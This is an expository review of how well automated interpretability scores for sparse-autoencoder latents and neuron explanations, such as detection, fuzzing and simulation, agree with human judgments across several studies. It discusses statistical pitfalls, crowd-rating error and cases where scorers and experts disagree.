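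Researchers can also divide an observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate the true correlation. This requires good estimates of both reliabilities. If the estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and can exceed 1. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If a person and a model score a latent on the same few passages, and those passages are unusually easy, both scores will be too high. The correlation will then overstate how well the two agree about the latent in general.

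### How many features, and which ones

A correlation from a small sample of features can be well off by luck. The usual way to calculate how far is to transform the correlation:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3) for n features. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of z, and reversing the transformation converts its ends back into correlations. The first version of Paulo and Belrose's study compared people and models on 56 latents. With that sample size and an observed correlation of 0.50, z is 0.549 and the margin is 0.269, so the interval for the correlation runs from 0.27 to 0.67. The score would account for about 7% of the variance in human judgments at the bottom of that range and about 45% at the top.

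| Number of features | 95% interval for an observed r of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 56 | 0.27 to 0.67 |
| 105 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.43 to 0.56 |

Testing each feature on more passages makes the individual scores more reliable, but only testing more features can make up for an unlucky choice of features. The interval also assumes a random sample and covers only the population the researchers sampled from, so it doesn't apply to a different SAE.

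Researchers sometimes choose very clear and very unclear features to check that a score can tell them apart. This is reasonable, but it inflates the correlation between the score and human ratings. For example, three clear features might score 90, 80 and 70, and three unclear ones 40, 30 and 20, while people rate the clear ones 70, 80 and 90 and the unclear ones 20, 30 and 40. The score reverses people's ranking within each group, but the correlation across all six features is 0.81 because the gap between the groups is larger than the differences within them.

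The effect is also large in less contrived cases. If both measurements follow bell curves and correlate at 0.50 across a whole dictionary, keeping only the latents in the top and bottom tenths by score raises the expected correlation to about 0.72. Keeping only the middle half lowers it to about 0.21. Each correlation is correct for its own set of latents, but only the 0.50 applies to latents picked at random from the dictionary.

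### When the human side misleads

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that crowd studies measure only recall when they show raters only a neuron's top examples. In one image network they studied, a neuron seems to activate only on Alpine ibex and mountain goats. The explanation "animals" would fit all its top images, so raters might well approve of it, even though most pictures of animals don't activate the neuron. Raters can reveal this problem only if they also see images that don't activate the neuron.

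*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, has raters mark which images contain the concept named in the explanation, then correlates those marks with the neuron's activations across their whole range. This test is fairer, but it has the same problem as the lizard example, where wrong marks far outnumbered right ones. The later version also puts the crowd workers' error rate at about 23%, rather than 13%.

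Labeling errors greatly lower the correlation, especially for rare concepts. Suppose correct labels would have a correlation of 0.8 with the neuron's activations. If one rater labels each image and errs at random 23% of the time, the expected correlation is about 0.43 for a concept that appears in half the images and about 0.10 for one that appears in 1% of them.

The researchers' first remedy is to choose the images more carefully. They use SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, to estimate which images contain the concept. They then sample more heavily from images that should contribute most to the correlation, mainly those where both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate are high. They spread a fifth of the sampling probability evenly over all images in case SigLIP is wrong. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weight each image in inverse proportion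 to its probability of being chosen. This cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold.

Their other remedy combines several ratings of an image using Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5% and an error rate of 23%, three "yes" ratings out of three make the concept 66% likely, and two out of three make it only 15% likely. A majority vote would count both cases as a definite yes. This cuts the number of ratings needed per image to about a third.

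Together, the remedies reduce the cost about 40-fold, revised from the earlier version's estimate of 150-fold. A study of 1,000 neuron–explanation pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. At that budget, the researchers still expected the estimated correlation for each pair to be off by 20% to 25%, depending on the prior. Errors of that size matter less when averaging over 100 neurons than when ranking individual neurons.

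The prior can also mix a model's estimates into the human ratings. The researchers can replace the flat 5% prior with SigLIP's estimate for each image, which gives more accuracy for the same money. But one of the explanation methods in their study also relies on SigLIP. On neurons from one of the two networks, this method averaged 0.102 with the flat prior, just above the next-best method at 0.093. With SigLIP's prior, it led by 0.245 to 0.157. Some of the wider gap may come from reduced noise, but ratings that already contain SigLIP's estimates can't serve as an independent check on SigLIP.

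Better raters would help. *Beyond Top Activations* measures agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On ten test neurons, crowd workers reached 0.40 and three of the researchers reached 0.77. In the main study, crowd workers reached only 0.19 for one network and 0.27 for the other. Some of this disagreement arose because one method sometimes produced explanations such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody could look for in a picture. The researchers also warn that workers without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over accurate technical ones.

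On the test neurons, a purely human evaluation needed about 800 ratings per pair to be as accurate as SigLIP alone. These images had correct labels, so the researchers could tell whether the raters or SigLIP made an error. In a study without such labels, a score that disagreed with a few hundred crowd ratings might seem inaccurate even if the errors were in the ratings.

### Predicting new human results

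*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) avoided several of these problems by comparing human and automated scores on the same task, using image networks. A person sees nine images that strongly activate a unit of the network and nine that activate it weakly, then decides which of two new images activates it more. Guessing is right half the time. The human score for a unit is the share of correct answers. The task involves no written explanation.

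The automated version, the Machine Interpretability Score, uses a model called DreamSim that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each new image q, the program calculates Δ(q), its average similarity to the strongly activating images minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The probability of a correct choice is then

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

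where q⁺ is the image that really does activate the unit more, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The score is the average of p over 20 such tasks. The researchers set the constant α using 5% of the units that already had human scores. DreamSim's developers had trained it on human judgments of how alike images look, but not on judgments about units.

The researchers compared this score with existing results for 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people's answers per unit. Across individual units, the correlation was 0.80. Using a simulation, they estimated that the noise from having only about 30 answers per unit would limit the correlation to about 0.82. The observed correlation was therefore close to the highest these data could show, and distinguishing this score from a better one would take more human answers.

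They then made predictions about units that nobody had tested. In two networks, they computed the machine score for all of these units, selected the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people to do the task. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, and results for a random sample from the earlier data fell in between. Because the machine scores came first, nobody could have adjusted them to fit the new answers.

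The correlation on the new data was 0.85, but those units were hand-picked extremes, so the 0.80 is a better guide to ordinary units. The two new images in the task are also extremes, drawn from the most and least activating ones, so a person can do well without knowing what the unit does at moderate activations.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried two older measures of image similarity in place of DreamSim. Averaged over whole networks, scores from all three measures had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with the human averages, so the network averages alone gave no reason to prefer DreamSim. For individual units, however, the correlation was 0.80 with DreamSim, 0.70 with one of the older measures and about 0.50 with the other.

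## What have direct comparisons with people found?

The first comparisons on language models tested fairly weak kinds of agreement: which explanations people prefer, and which group of features they find clearer. Later studies measured the correlation between scores and human judgments of individual latents, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, depending largely on the score and the task people were given.

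### Preferences between explanations

Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and judge explanations of neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred the explanations with higher simulation scores. This is reasonable evidence that high-scoring explanations don't rely on hidden messages to the simulator, because people would have had no particular reason to prefer explanations that did. But scores that match people's preferences among explanations could still rank a confusing neuron above a clear one.

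The human evaluations also showed that the simulators used for scoring fell short of human performance, although larger ones did better. Some of the low scores that OpenAI published for GPT-2 neurons may therefore come from a simulator that misapplied a good explanation.

Other researchers soon treated a high simulation score as a sign that an explanation was right. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* tested new prompts partly by measuring how similar the resulting explanations were to OpenAI's. The comparison mostly used neurons with high simulation scores, on the grounds that OpenAI's explanations of those neurons were highly accurate. The paper's own 1-to-5 ratings were a useful second check because the raters looked at each neuron's activations, without having to assume that OpenAI's explanation was correct.

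Studies have also compared explanations written by people and by models. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people. Paulo and colleagues later found that explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70b and a human all got similar scores. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, in which a model writes texts to fit an explanation. The explanation's score is how much more strongly the unit activates on those texts than on unrelated ones. By this measure, the model's explanations of units in BERT, an older language model, scored higher than human explanations.

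That result is hard to interpret because the people may have missed part of the pattern, or the score may favour the way models phrase things, especially as SASC uses the same model to write the explanations and the test texts. Human judges can help distinguish between these possibilities. Atkinson and Feucht also describe MAIA, a system that explains units of image networks. Its developers built artificial neurons whose meaning they knew in advance, and people slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to human-written ones.

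### Averages over groups

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons. Their annotator was one of the authors and had helped to write the rubric. For each unit, he looked at passages from across the whole range of activation and at the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next, and formed an interpretation. He then awarded points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
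- how well the most active tokens fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the unit's effects on the output fit it (0 to 3), plus a point if the effects that didn't fit were clearly separate in size from those that did
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

The maximum score is 14, because a unit whose effects all fit can't earn the extra point. The annotator scored separate ranges of a unit's activation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant he could not form any hypothesis about the unit. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable but called this threshold very subjective.

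Claude's scores showed the same pattern. Claude predicted the activations of latents significantly better than those of neurons, and it was also better at predicting which tokens latents promote. The annotator and Claude used partly different evidence. The annotator used the unit's effects on the output to form his interpretation, while Claude wrote its explanation from the activating text alone.

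This agreement would be more impressive if the groups had been closer together. One group has a median of 12 out of 14 and the other a median of 0, so even a score that only detected whether a unit had any recognizable theme would have distinguished them. The rubric is also of little use for ranking the neurons against each other, because at least half of them are tied at 0. The 412 scored ranges amount to fewer than 412 independent judgments, because they come from 162 units and all the ranges of a unit share one interpretation.

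The team that proposed the JumpReLU SAE compared groups that were much more alike. Five people rated latents from 81 SAEs for the model Gemma 2 9B. The SAEs were of three types, JumpReLU, TopK and Gated, which differ in how they keep most latents at zero. Each type was represented at three layers, three places within each layer and three levels of sparsity. Each person rated one latent from every SAE, in random order, giving 405 ratings in all. The raters saw examples from the full range of activation and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether the latent was mostly about one thing.

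Human ratings were similar for all three types. The simulation scores from Gemini Flash were also similar, although Gated SAEs averaged slightly lower than JumpReLU SAEs. The scores varied far more among latents of the same type than between types. Google reported both results again when it released its first Gemma Scope dictionaries, so the two releases count as one comparison with people.

When two measures both show little difference, that is weak evidence that they agree, because two measures made of pure noise would show the same. With 135 ratings for each type, the share of "yes" answers would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to stand out from chance, so the human study could easily have missed a modest difference. The simulation scores weren't pure noise, since latents from the SAE with random weights scored markedly worse. The human study didn't include that SAE, but including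 it would have better tested whether people and the score agree, because the difference in scores was so large.

The simulation test was also lenient because Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, with the true values now hidden. An explanation that fit those passages and little else would have scored well.

### Ratings of individual explanations

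Paulo and colleagues moved from groups to single latents. They gave people an explanation and a passage, and asked how the two were related. The four options were:

1. The explanation is not related to the text.
2. It is vaguely related to the text.
3. It is incomplete, but present in the text.
4. It describes the activation of the tokens.

The researchers averaged the answers for each latent over at least five passages, using 81 explanations and 700 passages in all. The Spearman correlation between these averages and the automated scores for the same explanations was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

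The order makes sense given the question. An explanation has to account for the active tokens to get from the third option to the fourth, and fuzzing tests that. Embedding and surprisal depend more on the general subject of the passage, so they do not reliably distinguish a vague explanation from a precise one. The gap between fuzzing and embedding is much too large to be due to chance. The gap between fuzzing and detection is less certain. A difference of 0.10 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two scores are as closely related on these 81 explanations as on the larger set of 800.

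Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score where possible, because each method fails in different ways. On these ratings, the benefit depends on which scores are combined. Simulation and detection match the human ratings almost equally well but correlate at only 0.44 with each other, so each must reflect something about the ratings that the other does not. If that figure also holds for these explanations, averaging a latent's ranks on the two scores would give a correlation of about 0.70 with the human ratings, as good as fuzzing alone. Averaging fuzzing and detection in the same way would give about 0.69, which is no improvement on fuzzing.

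However, the scale doesn't let raters mark down an explanation for being too broad. If the explanation of the "don't stop" latent is just "the word 'stop'", a rater who reads "They won't stop singing", with "stop" marked, could reasonably choose the third or the fourth option. None of the options covers the bus stop passage, which fits the explanation but doesn't activate the latent. *Beyond Top Activations* points out that most human studies of neuron explanations have the same gap.

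This may put detection at a disadvantage. A detection scorer has to reject non-activating passages, so an explanation that is too broad loses points. If the raters gave the same explanation full marks, the correlation would fall even though the detection score was accurate. A correlation of 0.59 could therefore understate how well detection measures explanation quality, though the published figures don't show by how much.

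*From Input to Output* had people rate more ambitious explanations. Its system, DAFI, writes three descriptions of each latent: what activates it, what it does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. In the paper's example, a latent is active on "cat" and "kitten" and makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely, so the third description would say that it turns talk of cats into affectionate language. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grades the third description from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supports the connection, and 4 or more is a pass.

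Two researchers with experience of interpreting SAEs graded the same descriptions for 40 latents. Neither saw the model's grades or the other's. Their grades had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's. The model agreed with the first researcher on whether a description passed for 38 of the 40 latents, and with the second for 37. The two researchers agreed with each other for 37, so the model matched each researcher's pass-or-fail decisions about as often as the researchers matched each other's.

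The researchers agreed less about what kind of connection an account described than about whether the account was plausible. Each researcher labelled the input and output of a latent as equivalent in meaning, different but linked, or unconnected, and their labels matched for only 70% of the latents.

Simulation and detection scores measure whether predictions match recorded activations, whereas this grade is only DeepSeek's opinion on whether the evidence supports an explanation. If both people and the model are inclined to accept a neat story about cats and affection, they will agree even when the story is wrong. The system also scores its description of what activates a latent by testing it on newly written texts, but the comparison with human ratings covers only the grade for the connection.

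### People doing the model's task

Paulo and Belrose did intruder detection themselves instead of using ratings. The task comes from research on topic models, programs that sort words into themes. In 2009, researchers in that field began testing themes by having people pick the word that didn't belong. Paulo and Belrose used whole passages instead of single words because many latents are active on several tokens in a row.

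The first version of their study covers 56 latents, about 14 from each of four layers of SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters. The authors judged 10 to 20 sets of passages for most latents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged at least 50. On average, the authors found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest decile. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents, but on about one in seven they scored below 30%, not far from the 20% expected from guessing.

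The Pearson correlation between the human scores and Claude's was 0.84. The human scores are noisy because there were so few sets per latent, so the underlying agreement is probably somewhat higher, perhaps around 0.9. On this task, at least, the latents that are hard for people are mostly hard for Claude too.

Despite the high correlation, people did better than Claude on most of the latents. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the model isn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. They sort latents into five bands by accuracy, from not interpretable (below 20%) to very interpretable (above 80%). Anyone who used Claude's accuracy to estimate how many latents in a dictionary people could understand would get too low a number.

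Some of the gap may come from the procedure. Even with the latents shuffled, a person who has seen a dozen sets from one latent may well recognize the pattern in the next set, while Claude started fresh each time. Testing each person only once on each latent would remove this advantage but would require many more people.

Paulo and Belrose also computed other scores for the same 56 latents and compared them with human accuracy at finding intruders. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.50 for detection, and 0.48 for example embedding scoring, a new method that resembles the image score of Zimmermann and colleagues. In this method, an embedding model converts passages into lists of numbers. The program then checks whether a new activating passage is closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones, and whether a new non-activating passage is closer to other non-activating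 ones. The method needs no explanation of the latent and uses a model with only 22 million parameters.

The embedding-based method is very fast, but it is poor at distinguishing passages from different deciles of the same latent's activations. Its AUC was fairly close to the chance level of 0.5 even for distant deciles, although it reached 0.64 to 0.70 for the strongest decile. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the method underestimates how interpretable latents are, because the embedding model is small and its output tends to reflect the whole passage rather than focus on the active tokens.

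On the 40 latents that two people judged, Claude's accuracy correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The two people's accuracies correlated at 0.87 with each other, which is surprisingly high for only three to five sets per latent. If people's true accuracy on different latents averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, two people who each judged four sets per latent, with no sets in common, would have an expected correlation of only about 0.72. Those assumed figures would fit the shares of easy and hard latents in the main comparison. Luck could explain some of the excess, but the likelier reason is that both people judged the same sets, so an unusually easy or hard set raised or lowered both of their scores. If so, 0.87 overestimates how well two people would agree about the latents in general.

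Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, had people do a form of detection. The paper proposes a way to train SAEs so that a single concept is less likely to be spread over several latents, and the human study checked the automated score used to evaluate that method. Three people recruited from a university, with high-school-level English, worked through 30 latents. For each latent, they read passages with the active words highlighted, wrote an explanation of up to 30 words, and then said which of 15 new passages would activate it. GPT-5-mini did the same, so the comparison covers both writing explanations and using them.

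The people's predictions matched the model's 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time. Some agreement is expected because most of the passages don't activate the latent, but two people who each picked 4 of the 15 passages at random would agree on only about 61% of them. The match is more striking because each person worked from their own explanation.

One of the paper's worked examples shows why judges can easily agree. The explanation is about words for round or circular shapes. Nine of the 15 test passages have nothing to do with shapes, such as those about a Syrian mother and a broken Facebook feature. Another five clearly describe something round, such as a watch bezel or a crater. Only one is doubtful, a passage about the eleventh round of a 2020 racing series. Two sensible judges could disagree about it because it uses "round" in a different sense.

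The correlations were much less impressive than the match rates. Jin and colleagues compared each person's scores for the 30 latents with the model's scores and found Pearson correlations of 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, an average of 0.74. They conclude that GPT-5-mini is a suitable stand-in for human evaluators. Their results support this well for predicting which passages activate a latent, but less well for ranking latents by how clear they are.

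### Why the correlations differ

The results depend partly on how much the latents in a sample differ from one another. The match rates for *C2R* mean that the three people disagreed with the model on 10, 15 and 11 of 450 predictions, or about 12 on average, so most of the latents produced no disagreement. But the scores hardly varied. SAEs of the two types in the human study averaged about 0.92 on the automated score, or a little over one mistake in 15 passages, so a single disagreement could move a latent a long way up or down the ranking.

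A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a person and the model disagree about one passage for each of 12 latents and about nothing for the other 18, and the disagreements raise the person's score as often as they lower it. If the number of correct answers per latent has a standard deviation of 0.88, the expected correlation is 0.74. If the latents varied more, with a standard deviation of 3, it would be 0.98. The correlation also depends on which latents the disagreements fall on. The third annotator disagreed with the model 11 times and the first 10 times, but the third had the higher correlation, 0.86 compared with 0.74.

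*From Input to Output* has the opposite problem. The researchers deliberately chose 40 latents with low, middling and high grades, which are easier to rank than the grades of a random sample. The average grade across all 250 latents in their main experiment was 4.0 out of 5, so a random sample would have contained far fewer poor explanations. When a second language model regraded the connections from the full set, its grades had a Spearman correlation of only 0.65 with the first model's. The wider spread of the 40 latents probably explains at least some of the difference, in which case the researchers' 0.81 and 0.78 are too high for latents chosen at random. The second model may also have been a poorer match for the first than the two researchers were.

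Agreement with people also depends on the task. Paulo and Belrose offer the clearest evidence of this because they change only the score and keep the human results and latents the same. The correlation with people falls from 0.84 for intruder detection to 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Both drops are larger than chance would usually produce with 56 latents.

Each drop has a plausible cause. Fuzzing needs an explanation and intruder detection doesn't, so a poor explanation can lower a latent's fuzzing score without making the intruder harder for people to find. Detection also needs an explanation, and its passages have no marked tokens, whereas tokens were marked for both the fuzzing scorer and the people looking for intruders. Fuzzing's advantage may come partly from sharing this format with the human test. A human test with unmarked passages might favour detection.

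The 0.50 is relevant to anyone who uses the SAEBench score in place of human judgment, because that score is a form of detection. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* traces its use of a language model as judge to Paulo and colleagues, whose comparison with human ratings gave 0.59 for detection. The test in *C2R* is closer to SAEBench's. It has 15 test passages instead of 14, and the scorer also lists the passages it expects to activate the latent or answers "None". The average correlation with people in that test was 0.74.

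These figures can all be right because they measure different things. The 0.74 measures how well a model's detection results agree with a person's, while the 0.50 measures how well a model's detection results track how easily people spot the latent's pattern without an explanation. A study of how the two are related would need the same people to do both tasks on the same latents.

Small samples account for some of the remaining variation. With 30 latents, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.74 runs from 0.52 to 0.87. That range includes both the 0.59 for detection in Paulo and colleagues' study and the 0.84 for intruder detection, so these numbers alone are not enough to conclude that one kind of comparison produces better agreement than another. Differences between scores within a single study are more trustworthy because all the scores are compared with the same human judgments of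 the same latents.

Finally, the results depend on who the judges were. Paulo and Belrose designed the intruder task, and they knew how the program chose the intruders and marked random tokens in them. The annotator for *Towards Monosemanticity* helped write his own rubric, although he didn't know which units were latents. Researchers who study latents every day may have learned to notice the same things they prompt a model to look for, which would raise agreement. An ordinary reader might find the same latents harder, or have trouble with different ones.

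Even people with similar backgrounds differ in their judgments. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one of Paulo and Belrose's two judges and 0.69 with the other, and that gap is unlikely to be luck because the two judges agreed so closely with each other. Correlations for the three annotators in *C2R* ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. With only one judge, either study could have reported a correlation in the 0.60s or one in the 0.80s. Averaging several people's scores before comparing them with the model's would make the result depend less on the choice of judge. Jin and colleagues instead averaged the three separate correlations, each of which is still affected by the noise in one person's scores.

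### The results in one table

Correlations are with individual features. The two studies of groups and the study of preferences have none to list.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | How many | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Contractors | Explanations of neurons | Neurons in GPT-2 | People preferred explanations with higher simulation scores |
| Bricken and colleagues | One author, who didn't know which units were latents | How interpretable latents and neurons are | 412 activation ranges from 162 units | Median of 12 for latents and 0 for neurons; Claude also did better on latents |
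| The JumpReLU study, repeated for Gemma Scope | Five raters | Whether a latent is mostly about one thing | 405 ratings across 81 SAEs | Little difference between three types of SAE, for raters or simulation |
| Paulo and colleagues | Human evaluators | How well an explanation fits a passage | 81 explanations, 700 passages | Spearman: fuzzing 0.69, simulation 0.60, detection 0.59, surprisal 0.34, embedding 0.32 |
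| Paulo and Belrose, first version | The authors | Which passage is the intruder | 56 latents | Pearson: intruder detection 0.84, fuzzing 0.69, detection 0.50, example embedding 0.48 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three people from a university | Which passages activate a latent, after writing an explanation | 30 latents, 450 predictions each | 97.3% of predictions matched; Pearson 0.74 on average (0.63 to 0.86) |
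| *From Input to Output* | Two researchers, who didn't see the model's grades | How plausibly an explanation connects a latent's input and output | 40 latents, chosen to span low to high grades | Spearman 0.81 and 0.78; same pass-or-fail verdict for 38 and 37 latents |

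## On which features do scores and people disagree?

Even with a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8, a score and a person can disagree badly about some features. Parkhamchuk and Payne looked for such cases in a study for the fall 2025 cohort of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). They used Delphi, a software library that Paulo and colleagues released for writing and scoring explanations. They first judged Delphi's explanations themselves, then had experts write alternative explanations and scored those in the same way.

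### Experts against the automated pipeline

Parkhamchuk and Payne used the first 50 latents from a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma 2 2B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote explanations of them. Under the researchers' own five criteria, an explanation should account for most of the latent's activations, take only one or two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output.

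By these criteria, 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) were deficient. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the latent, although the latent seemed easier to understand through its effect on the output. Two were false, and three were unclear or too long. With only 50 latents, the 95% interval for the share of deficient explanations is about 26% to 52%.

The researchers compared explanations of 27 latents from Delphi, an agent, and a group of interpretability researchers. The agent could test its ideas on new text, turn a latent up while the model was writing, and revise its explanation. The group used similar tools on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting latents. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all the explanations.

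| Source of explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best average score on only one latent. The study's summary lists 58% for the experts and 82% and 84% for the other methods, but the 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other figures are averages over all three scores. The experts' average over all three was 67.6%.

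### Did the scorer fail, or did the experts?

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer gives good explanations lower scores than they deserve. They argue that a latent's strongest activations often look clean, but weaker ones make up more than 98% of the total and are much noisier. An expert who takes the weak activations into account has to add qualifications, and the scorer makes mistakes when applying them. Alternatively, the experts' explanations may really be worse at predicting when a latent is active, even if they have other merits.

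Replacing the scorer with people would help test these two readings. If the scorer is at fault, people who read the experts' explanations should do well on the same passages, and a more capable scorer should narrow the gap. If the explanations are at fault, people should do badly too. The study's scores all come from one language model, so they can't directly show which reading is right, but individual latents give some clues.

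Delphi's explanation of one latent, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. An expert wrote that the latent activates on "so" and "thus" in the phrases "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The expert's explanation scored 59%, even though it includes all of Delphi's and adds only two phrases with similar meanings.

If both explanations were tested on similar passages, the scorer must have made the mistake. In a test of 200 passages, a score of 97.5% means five errors, so nearly all the activating passages presumably contain "so far" and nearly all the others don't. Anyone who applied the expert's explanation literally would accept the same passages and make extra errors only on non-activating passages that contain "thus far" or "to date". But a score of 59% means 82 errors, and those two phrases are far too rare in ordinary text to cause that many. The scorer may have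 accepted any passage with the word "to", or rejected passages that didn't contain all three phrases.

The expert's explanation isn't much more useful than Delphi's. If "so far" alone identifies nearly all the activating passages, the other two phrases account for very few of them. This latent also doesn't fit the researchers' argument about weak activations being noisy, because Delphi normally draws its test passages from the whole range of activation, and the short explanation worked for almost all of them.

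An expert explained a second latent as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this explanation scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. Both scores are below chance, so the scorer was wrong more often than right. Either it misapplied "nonstandard", or the explanation reversed the pattern. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the first is more likely because the explanation held up when they tested it by hand.

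A third case supports the other reading. An expert wrote that a latent anticipates a next token related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's, which described the text that activates the latent, scored 85.5%. The expert may well have been right about what the latent does, but the explanation does little to help a reader recognize the text that activates it.

The averages are also ambiguous. The experts were less than two points behind on embedding, which compares the meaning of an explanation with that of each passage. We would expect this if their explanations had the right content and the scorer misapplied it. But embedding mostly reflects a passage's general subject, so it could easily miss a loss of precision about particular words.

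The experts' average over the three scores was 19.5 points below Delphi's on latents where a single token made up at least half of the activation, and 16.7 points below on latents where no token made up even a tenth. If qualifications about noisy activations were the main problem, the gap should have been larger in the second group, whose latents are active on many different tokens. Each group had only five latents, so the difference could be luck, but it doesn't support the idea that complicated latents caused the gap.

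Explanations written by people don't always score badly. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, human explanations of 100 latents did as well as Llama 3.1 70b's on detection and better on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against 0.29. Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts probably scored lower because their explanations had to cover edge cases and effects on the output, and a detection test doesn't measure how well an explanation describes those effects. EleutherAI had already warned in 2024 that people don't always write with fuzzing and detection in mind, and that explanations they find good might need different scoring methods.

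Both readings are probably right, for different latents, but a sample of 27 latents from one dictionary can't show how often each applies. The claim that the experts' explanations were better also rests on the researchers' own criteria, which the experts wrote their explanations to satisfy. Independent judges who didn't know the source of each explanation would have made the comparison fairer.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also treat the experts' low scores as weak evidence that the quality of the dictionary limits how high any explanation can score. The experts' explanations had a different purpose, so their low scores are little evidence of such a limit. There is better evidence in the best score from any source, which averaged 91.6% for latents concentrated on a single token and 76.7% for the most diffuse ones. Even so, a better explanation might exist that none of the three sources found.

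### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for EleutherAI's "stop" latent because it also fits bus stops, while "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow because it misses "won't stop".

Detection scores are usually much lower for an explanation that is too narrow than for one that is too broad. Suppose half the activating passages contain "don't stop" and half "won't stop", and one in 100 of the other passages contains "stop" in some other sense. A broad explanation such as "stop" matches every activating passage and 1% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 0.995. A narrow one such as "don't stop" misses half the activating passages and scores 0.75. If all the non-activating passages contained "stop", the broad explanation would fall to 0.5, while the narrow one would stay at 0.75. A person who thinks of bus stops will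 therefore mark down the broad explanation even though it scores 0.995.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested how well the first automated explanations matched the text on which neurons were active. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations from GPT-4 had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. They also collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the explanation.

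The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. The neurons were inactive on about a third of the examples that fit their explanations, and about half of the text that activated them didn't fit. All of the explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and within that range the score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall. The correlation would probably have been higher across all neurons, where scores vary more, but the score didn't help in choosing among these high-scoring explanations.

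The researchers show how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five strongly activating passages and five random ones. If a fraction p of ordinary passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages will expose the error is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

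If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the test will miss the error 99.5% of the time. A test that deliberately included both years would catch it.

GPT-4's explanation of the neuron, "days of the week", was both too broad and too narrow because it left out the preposition "on". The neuron was active on days only when they followed "on", as in "on Wednesday". It was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on".

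These results are for neurons in an old model. Latents usually have fewer meanings than neurons, but their explanations are still often too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) describes a latent that is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with three wins under her belt", but whose automated explanation was just "belt".

*FADE* is a set of four measurements that separate different ways in which an explanation can fail:

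- **Clarity:** whether new texts written to fit the explanation activate the feature more than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness:** whether the feature is more active on real passages that contain the concept than on those that don't.
- **Purity:** whether the feature's strong activations are only on passages that contain the concept.
- **Faithfulness:** whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

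The "belt" explanation scored well on responsiveness and purity because the real passages that activate the latent do contain some kind of belt. It scored badly on clarity because a model given only the word "belt" will write about clothing. The explanation would mislead a human reader in the same way.

Sometimes an explanation is too broad because the latent has gaps. If one latent responds to mathematics and another to algebra, training can favour activating only the algebra latent on algebra text, since that keeps fewer latents active. The mathematics latent then does not activate on text that people would call mathematical. Because of this effect, called absorption, a natural explanation such as "mathematics" will be wrong about some passages.

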